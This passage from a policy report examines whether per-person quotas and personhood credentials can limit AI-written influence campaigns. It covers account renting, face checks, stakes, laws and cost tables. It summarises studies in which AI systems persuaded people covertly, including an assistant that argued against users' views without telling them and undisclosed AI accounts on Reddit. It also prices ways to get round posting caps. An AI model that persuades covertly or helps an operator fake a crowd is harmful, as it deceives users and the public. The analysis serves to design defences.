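But the records do not include players' ages, and minors may be too few to affect the total. Tencent reported that they accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If they also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and all of them had stopped, the share would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, which is less than it ordinarily varied from week to week. The data also come mostly from the games of small companies, which may have ignored the rule. Zendle and colleagues mention account sharing as one possible explanation but could not test it, so their study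 does not show that renting defeated the limits.

By contrast, *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study, found that reported play fell. It surveyed 459 rural adolescents three times in the year after the 2021 rule. Average play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week among those whose answers suggested smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the others. The study had no comparison group, and adolescents may not admit to forbidden play. The paper lists borrowed accounts, bought accounts and relatives' face scans as ways some may have avoided the rule.

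Perhaps the limits reduced casual play and determined players rented accounts. An influence operator resembles the determined player but has a larger budget. Renting helps the operator less, though, because one adult account frees a child from the limit altogether, while an operator who rents a capped credential gets only one more person's quota and has to find another lender for the next.

### Repeated face checks

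Tencent has spent years trying to make sure the person playing is the person who registered. In July 2021 it introduced a face scan for night-time play in more than 60 games, and Fortune (2021) reported that the company would treat anyone who refused or failed the scan as a minor. Nearly two years later, some children were still playing on adult accounts they had rented or bought, according to China Daily's *Efforts sought to curb minors' online addiction* (2023).

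In the summer of 2024 Tencent added a lock for accounts it suspects of being rented. Tencent restricts the account unless the user passes a face check on the device in use within three minutes. TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025) reports that Tencent used the lock more than eight million times in about half a year. These were suspected rather than confirmed rentals, but the number suggests that Tencent still considered renting a large problem three years after it had gone to court.

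The short deadline helps because an owner in another city cannot easily appear in front of the right device in time. It is less effective against owners whom the operator pays to be available, as Idena's operators did for every test. If the forum described earlier required a ten-second face check before each post, the checks for the operator's 225 rented posts would take 50 people less than 40 minutes a day in total. Honest members would also have to spend ten seconds on a check before each post, and the system would regularly scan their faces.

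A face check also cannot establish whose opinion a post expresses. Someone can pass the check and then paste in the operator's text, and the forum has no way to detect it.

### Stakes and replaceable credentials

Idena's stake made accounts risky to buy because the seller could take them back. Replaceable credentials create a similar risk. World planned to let people return to an Orb for a new World ID that would cancel the old one, which would let a seller cancel an ID after being paid for it.

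Both measures weaken when the operator pays in instalments, because a person who expects another payment next week has a reason to leave the credential alone, though instalments also turn a single purchase into a continuing expense for the operator. A stake offers no protection if the operator held the key from the start. On Idena, the pool operators collected the stakes themselves when they closed accounts, so the deposit meant to discourage them became part of their income.

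A service could instead confiscate a deposit from anyone it catches renting out their quota. It would have to detect the renting, and a deposit large enough to deter people would keep out honest members who could not afford it. In May 2022 Idena moved partway towards such a system by making rewards depend on how much each account had at stake. One of the three largest networks of pools disappeared after the change. Ohlhaver and colleagues say the change shifted incentives away from puppeteering but caused other problems. Idena also gave up part of its original aim, since people with more money at stake now earned more.

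Idena's rule of one vote per pool is hard to copy. Pool operators accepted it because they wanted the rewards and did not care much about voting. Someone who wants many votes, or wants to look like many people, has no reason to declare that their accounts belong together.

### Tokens that put the owner at risk

Cryptographers have proposed tokens that would make lending dangerous for the owner. *Clear Human Web* describes two such schemes. One reveals the identity of anyone who exceeds their limit, as k-times anonymous authentication does. If an owner and a renter both use the quota without keeping count, they may exceed the limit and reveal the owner's identity. A pair who stay within the limit remain anonymous, so the scheme penalizes careless sharing more than renting.

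Under the other scheme, a seller who helps a buyer use a token risks losing the whole credential, because the buyer can steal the secret behind it. That risk might deter someone who also uses the credential for banking or medical records, but it would do little to deter someone who uses it for nothing else. On Idena, people gave strangers their keys for a few dollars, and some did not know that the keys mattered.

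Neither scheme is an internet standard, and Porcelli's system would need new wallet functions to use either. The schemes also have no effect on people who post the operator's text themselves, because those people never give anyone a token.

Like Idena's stake, the second scheme relies on buyers and sellers distrusting each other. A middleman can reduce that distrust by holding the payment until both sides have done their part, as RentAHuman offers to do. A Dark DAO would enforce a vote seller's promise automatically. A middleman who arranges thousands of rentals also has a reputation to protect, and may earn more by keeping sellers than by robbing one of them.

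### Smaller quotas

A lower quota leaves less to rent. If the forum of 1,000 cut its quota from five posts a day to one, 50 people who post every other day would have only 25 unused posts a day, instead of 225. The operator's share of the forum would fall from 31% to about 5%. If the 50 stopped posting and rented out their full quotas, the operator's share would be just under 10%.

The preferred version of *Clear Human Web* limits each person to one appearance per site in each epoch, so anyone who rents out that appearance has to stay away from the site until the epoch ends. The limit also means that 50 lenders can supply only 50 personas, compared with 250 under a limit of five appearances.

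An active member would probably want a good price for renting out their quota. But someone who never visits the site gives up nothing, and most people never visit most sites. The same person could rent out their quota on a hundred forums without noticing any loss. A quota that low would also restrict the forum's most talkative honest members.

### Laws against renting

Chinese courts have acted against the businesses that arrange rentals. In September 2021 a court ordered two companies in Hubei province to stop renting out *Honor of Kings* accounts and a third to stop advertising them, according to Pandaily's *Tencent receives $46,906 in lawsuit with game account rental platform*. Tencent also won 300,000 yuan, a tenth of what it had asked for, from the rental platform 8868. The court found that the platform had encouraged users to break their agreements with Tencent and had competed unfairly,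 Superpixel reports. Rentals continued after these rulings, as Tencent's later locks show.

Election law is a closer model. United States federal law limits how much each person may give to a candidate, which is a per-person quota on money. To protect that quota, it forbids people to give in someone else's name or to knowingly let others use theirs, as straw donors do. It also prohibits both paying for votes and accepting payment for them. A law on personhood credentials could likewise punish both those who pay to use a credential and those who knowingly rent one out.

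Even a small chance of punishment could raise the price lenders charge. If one lender in a hundred were caught and fined $500, the average loss would be $5, several times what RentAHuman's listings offered for a follow or a comment. Investigators of straw donors can compare names with bank records, but a good personhood system deliberately leaves no such trail, so a case would have to begin with a recruiter's advertisement, a payment or an informant. An operator abroad might be beyond investigators' reach, while the lenders, who are often the poorest people involved, would be easy to prosecute. The word "knowingly" would at least protect people like the Idena participants who never saw their keys.

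The law would also need to allow ordinary paid speech, such as that of employees who answer customers online and paid canvassers for political campaigns. A ban on handing over a credential is fairly easy to define, but it would not cover people who post an operator's words themselves. A ban on paying for posts would cover them, along with a great deal of legitimate work. Requiring people to disclose when they are paid for a post would restrict less speech, but it would depend on the honesty of people who had agreed to hide the arrangement.

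Targeting recruitment may be more practical, much as the British ban on SIM farms targets equipment. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to screen RentAHuman's listings for signs such as requests to open accounts or offers of many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged 51 of those to be abusive. They wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the screening would probably work less well on new ones, and a careful operator could change the wording to avoid them. But an operator who wants hundreds of lenders has to reach many strangers, which would be harder without a public marketplace.

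## What a campaign costs under a limit and how much influence it buys

Under a cap, an operator has to pay for credentials as well as text. Suppose the operator wants A actions a day, each credential allows Q, and each costs p. The campaign then needs A ÷ Q credentials. If the service catches a share d of them every day and the operator replaces each one, credentials for T days cost

(A ÷ Q) × p × (1 + dT)

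The 1 pays for the original set and dT for the replacements.

### Accounts for 100,000 replies a day

An operator needs 500 accounts to post 100,000 replies a day under X's daily limit of 200 replies per account, and 10,000 accounts if the limit is ten. The table uses prices of ten cents, the average for an X phone verification in the University of Cambridge index, and $13, the median offer Mehta and Deshkumar found in RentAHuman's account-fraud listings.

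| Replies allowed per account per day | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $13 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | $50 | $6,500 |
| 10 | 10,000 | $1,000 | $130,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $1.3 million |

These sums are illustrations based on asking prices. An operator who needed 10,000 people might have to pay the last recruits much more than the first.

Bans raise the cost of a campaign. In the NATO experiment, VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts within four weeks. At a steady rate, that is about 11% of the remaining accounts each day. An operator who replaced every loss would have to buy about three more accounts over the four weeks for each one in use. The 10,000 accounts would then cost about $4,000 instead of $1,000 at the lower price per account, or $525,000 instead of $130,000 at the higher one. Rented credentials would also become harder to replace, because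 each permanent ban leaves one fewer person who can rent theirs out.

At ten cents an account, text costs more than accounts do. Kimi K3.1 Pro could write the replies for $160 a day, or $4,800 over 30 days. If no accounts are banned, the month's total is $4,850 with 500 phone-verified accounts and $134,800 with 10,000 rented credentials. The tighter quota requires 20 times as many credentials and each costs 130 times as much, so spending on them rises 2,600-fold, from $50 to $130,000. The total rises only about 28-fold because credentials were about 1% of the original bill.

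Some operators could afford $134,800 a month. One Chinese province reportedly had 300 people working on influence operations, and the sum comes to about $450 a month per person. A property developer trying to sway one planning decision would be more likely to give up or run a smaller campaign.

A reply from a rented account with a quota of ten a day costs about 4.5 cents, including the text. Buyers of fake engagement have paid similar prices. In a 2022 study co-written by Anton Dek and cited by the University of Cambridge, about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or five cents each.

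### What AI adds to a rented account

An account limited to 200 replies a day can publish 6,000 in 30 days. Few owners would write that many themselves, so most of the quota used to be of little value to someone renting the account unless they also paid a writer.

If a person takes a minute to write each reply, the 6,000 replies take 100 hours and cost $72 at the median Indonesian wage of 72 cents an hour that Ohlhaver and colleagues used for Idena. AI can write them for about $9.60. An operator willing to spend $85 on the account and its text could offer the owner only $13 if a person wrote the replies, but can offer about $75 if AI writes them.

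A low quota removes most of this advantage. At ten replies a day, the account can publish 300 in 30 days. A person takes five hours to write them, which costs $3.60, while AI writes them for about 50 cents. The operator can therefore offer the owner only about $3 more than before.

### Buying once or paying every period

An operator who buys accounts outright pays once, while one who rents them has to keep paying. Homayoun Maleki and three colleagues analyse this difference in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*. They define C(s,T) as the least an attacker must spend to have the influence of s participants for T periods, and divide it into three parts:

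C(s,T) = initial purchases + new spending in each period + coordination

An attacker can avoid new spending on a resource if they can divide it among identities, move it between them and use it again in the next period, and if influence depends only on the total amount. Money locked up in a blockchain to gain voting power and the computers that mine Bitcoin both meet these conditions. The attacker buys enough for s participants at the start and afterwards pays only for coordination. If coordination costs grow more slowly than s × T, where T is the number of periods, the cost per participant per period falls towards zero as the campaign gets larger and longer.

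With other resources, the amount an attacker must spend grows in proportion to s × T, because each participant can contribute only a limited amount per period and can't transfer it to another identity or save it for later. If taking part requires at least r per period, an attacker using s identities for T periods must spend at least r × s × T.

Buying 10,000 phone-verified accounts at ten cents each costs $1,000 whether the campaign lasts a month or a year, as long as the platform doesn't ban any. Hiring 10,000 people at a dollar a day each costs $300,000 for 30 days and $3.65 million for a year.

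If an operator can buy a credential outright, one payment is enough for the whole campaign, as with mining computers, because the credential lasts and brings a new quota every epoch. The quota itself seems closer to the hired people, since it limits what each person can do and any unused part expires at the end of the epoch.

Renting out a quota breaks the rule against transfers, because it lets somebody else use that quota. The guarantee that costs grow steadily therefore does not hold for a service whose members can rent out their quotas.

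Rent can still grow in proportion to s × T, since an operator who pays a dollar a week for each of s credentials pays s × T dollars over T weeks. But r no longer sets a minimum price. In the theorem, r is the unavoidable cost of taking part, but someone who never uses a forum gives up almost nothing by lending a credential for it, so the rent could be a few cents.

Idena came closer to the theorem's conditions because every account needed a person at every test. At an estimated 36 cents per account, an operator with 1,400 accounts had to spend about $500 on wages each epoch. A forum could also require a live check every epoch, which would raise the minimum rent.

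### Charging more for each extra identity

A strict limit of one identity per person may not be desirable even if a service can enforce it. Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, argues that it would leave people without pseudonyms, because nobody could keep a public account and a separate anonymous one on the same social network. Cryptography may hide who owns an account, but a government or an employer can demand that the owner reveal it. The United States, for example, has started to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Buterin thinks a fixed allowance of five accounts would also be risky, because officials would know to ask for all five.

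He also rejects a flat price per identity, because someone with a hundred times as much money could buy a hundred times as many identities. He notes that Twitter's $8 monthly fee for a checkmark was too low to seriously limit abuse.

Buterin suggests an ideal between these extremes, in which N identities cost N². Someone with ten times another person's resources can have ten times the votes, and also gains ten times as much from each vote that goes their way. The total benefit is 100 times as large, so the cost should be too. The table shows the effect if the first identity costs a dollar.

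| Identities | Cost at a flat price | Cost under Buterin's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 500 | $500 | $250,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |

An ordinary person can afford a second identity for another $3, while the 500th adds $999.

Charging these prices directly would require knowing which identities belong to the same person, which a private system hides. Buterin expects a similar result if services accept many kinds of identification and no kind dominates. Most people already have one or two kinds, and each additional kind takes more effort to get. IPTF, an Ethereum website, gives Gitcoin Passport (now called Human Passport) as a working example.

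The rising price applies only when one person collects many identities. An operator who rents from 500 people can rent each person's cheapest identity and pay 500 times the lowest price instead of 500² times. Buterin's proposal therefore addresses the problem of pseudonyms well but does little about renting.

### What one conversation can do

The calculations so far have counted every reply as equally useful to the operator. Experiments suggest that AI can be persuasive when people pay attention to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several studies in which AI influenced beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans. In one of them, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI and by 9 points after talking with a person.

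*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political opinions. In these, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models, which lasted nine minutes on average. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

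Giving the model personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A small downloadable model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after the researchers added a system that picked its most convincing replies. An operator who downloads a model to avoid API quotas therefore does not necessarily get less persuasive text.

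Conversations use up a posting quota quickly. For GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, a difference of 2.94 points. This implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. The conversations averaged seven turns, so if the AI writes once per turn, the effect is less than 1.5 points per post, compared with 7 for the single message. Many people can also read the same message. Under a tight cap, an operator would do better to publish a few good public posts than to argue with people one at a time, assuming people read the posts as carefully as the study's participants did.

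AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI, averaging about five turns, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

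A cap on signatures would not block these extra names, since each belongs to a different person who chose to sign. If each conversation raises the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, an operator would need about 5,100 conversations to gain 1,000 signatures.

### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what it costs to start such conversations outside a paid study. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and 55 people did. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about five cents in AI use. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, as their survey experiment suggested, winning one costs about $74.

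Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that persuading a voter with video advertisements costs $100. But they assumed that advertisements have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest estimate from 12 experts, while chatbots have their full experimental effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

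At Prolific's price of $2.39 per conversation, the 5,100 conversations needed for 1,000 petition signatures would cost about $12,000. Renting 1,000 credentials at $13 each to fake the signatures would cost $13,000. This suggests that when credentials are this expensive, persuading real people to sign could cost about as much as faking their signatures, though the comparison is rough because it combines British petition results with American recruitment costs.

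A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to recruit them, but it may rarely get a chance to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, the assistant in one group argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics.

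The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot question, the hidden campaign had an estimated effect of 1 percentage point, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points for the open argument. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. People in the hidden campaign did not need to spot a particular message to sense a problem. They rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

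The study tested an assistant, not fake forum members, so it is only indirect evidence about influence campaigns. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that thousands of brief replies together have as much effect as one conversation that holds someone's attention.

### How many voices it takes

Fake crowds are supposed to influence people by changing what they think everyone else believes. In *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small social network they built. In each of three separate weeks, about 100 Americans used it for three days to discuss climate change, transgender rights, AI, and Israel and Palestine. During two of the weeks, the researchers secretly ran six accounts, which published 100 prewritten posts among more than 2,000 from participants.

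After the right-wing campaign, participants' beliefs were 1.32 points further right on a 100-point scale than the control group's. They also placed themselves about two points further left relative to other Americans, which suggests they thought the public had become more right-wing. The left-wing campaign had no reliable effect on either measure.

The effects are small, as was the campaign, and the evidence for them is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Each campaign ran in only one group, whose members talked to one another, so one unusually forceful participant could have influenced everyone else that week. People who changed their view of the public were also no more likely to change their own beliefs.

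A posting cap would have had little effect on this campaign. The six accounts each averaged fewer than six posts a day, so a quota of five a day would have reduced their total from 100 posts to 90. If each account had required a different person, the researchers would have had to find six people, which would have cost $78 if each charged $13.

Another small covert campaign ran between November 2024 and March 2025, when University of Zurich researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments, an average of fewer than 17 a day. Two accounts could have posted them under a limit of ten a day each. Reddit banned the accounts after learning of the experiment.

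One account may be enough to influence people if they choose to listen to it. In an experiment from *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants followed an AI account at least once, and more than half of those followed it in all three rounds. People who followed it tended to move closer to the truth. About half the participants reported interacting with a bot, so suspicion did not stop the account from attracting followers. A dishonest operator might use such an account to mislead people.

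Researchers have not settled whether a message persuades better when it comes from many voices than when one voice repeats it the same number of times. Schroeder's concept of synthetic consensus assumes that apparently independent voices matter. But in simulations with AI agents, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage from spreading the same exposure over several sources. Experiments with people have likewise found that repetition makes a claim seem truer whether one source or several repeat it. A service should limit posts if exposure matters, but it should limit accounts if the number of voices matters, because a persona can post rarely and still seem to be another person who agrees.

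Simple signals of approval may do little in either case. Like counts barely affect people's estimates of how many others believe a headline, though comments can. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,442 Reddit posts and comments, most of which received a one-dollar award from an account that looked like either a person or a bot. The awards did not make recipients more active, and those who received one from a bot that said it had picked them by lottery wrote less. Some recipients did reply privately, so a signal of approval could still help an operator start a conversation.

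Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI agents could also shift a community's norms from the edges of its network, where people often begin to organise. They present this as a possibility, not an observed effect. Existing experiments do not establish how large a fake minority would need to be to shift norms, so a service cannot choose a quota known to keep every operator below that size.

### Which campaigns a cap makes more expensive

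How a tight cap affects a campaign depends heavily on what the campaign spends money on. The table compares 30-day costs under a loose and a tight limit. Under the loose limit, each account costs ten cents and can send 200 messages a day. Under the tight limit, each account needs a different person's credential, costs $13 and can send ten messages a day. The costs are calculated as if the service catches nobody, with text priced as in the example of 100,000 replies.

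| Campaign | Loose limit | Tight limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 fake votes in one poll | $40 | $5,213 | 130 times |
| 1,000 personas posting five times a day | $340 | $13,240 | 39 times |
| 100,000 replies a day | $4,850 | $134,800 | 28 times |
| 1,000 conversations a day with strangers | $5,770 | $110,400 | 19 times |
| Ten posts a day by a paid influencer | The influencer's fee | The same fee | None |

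The cost of votes reflects the full increase in the price of credentials because votes need no text. The personas stay within both posting quotas, so their extra cost comes entirely from finding a different person for each account.

The cost of conversations depends on how the operator finds people. When Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation, about one in 113 people who saw it wrote at least two messages. If strangers answered unsolicited messages at the same rate, an operator would have to send about 113,000 opening messages a day to start 1,000 conversations, and another 6,000 messages to complete them. Under a tight cap, this would cost about $160,000 a month. Advertising would cost less, at $3.68 per conversation or $110,400 a month, so the operator would probably switch to it, which limits how much a posting cap can add to the cost of this kind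 of campaign.

All the increases depend on the price of a credential. If people rented out their credentials for $2 instead of $13, the 100,000 daily replies would cost about five times as much as under the loose limit. At the alleged World ID price of $30, they would cost about 63 times as much.

By raising costs, a tight limit makes a campaign much harder to justify if its replies are not very persuasive. If advertising costs $100 per voter persuaded, the 30-day campaign of three million replies does better than advertising under the loose limit if it wins one voter per 62,000 replies. Under the tight limit, it has to win one per 2,200. If advertising costs only $7 per voter, the campaign has to win one per 4,400 replies under the loose limit and one per 160 under the tight one. Nobody knows how many votes such replies change.

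A per-person rate limit does not check the influence of someone who already has attentive followers. In the Rybar-linked campaign, the most popular account's tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as one from a small account, though each would count as one post under a limit. Schroeder and colleagues expect floods of AI posts to push people towards famous and verified accounts, which would make those accounts more valuable to an operator. A limit could reduce the flood, but it would also give operators another reason to pay for a large audience instead of creating a crowd of accounts.
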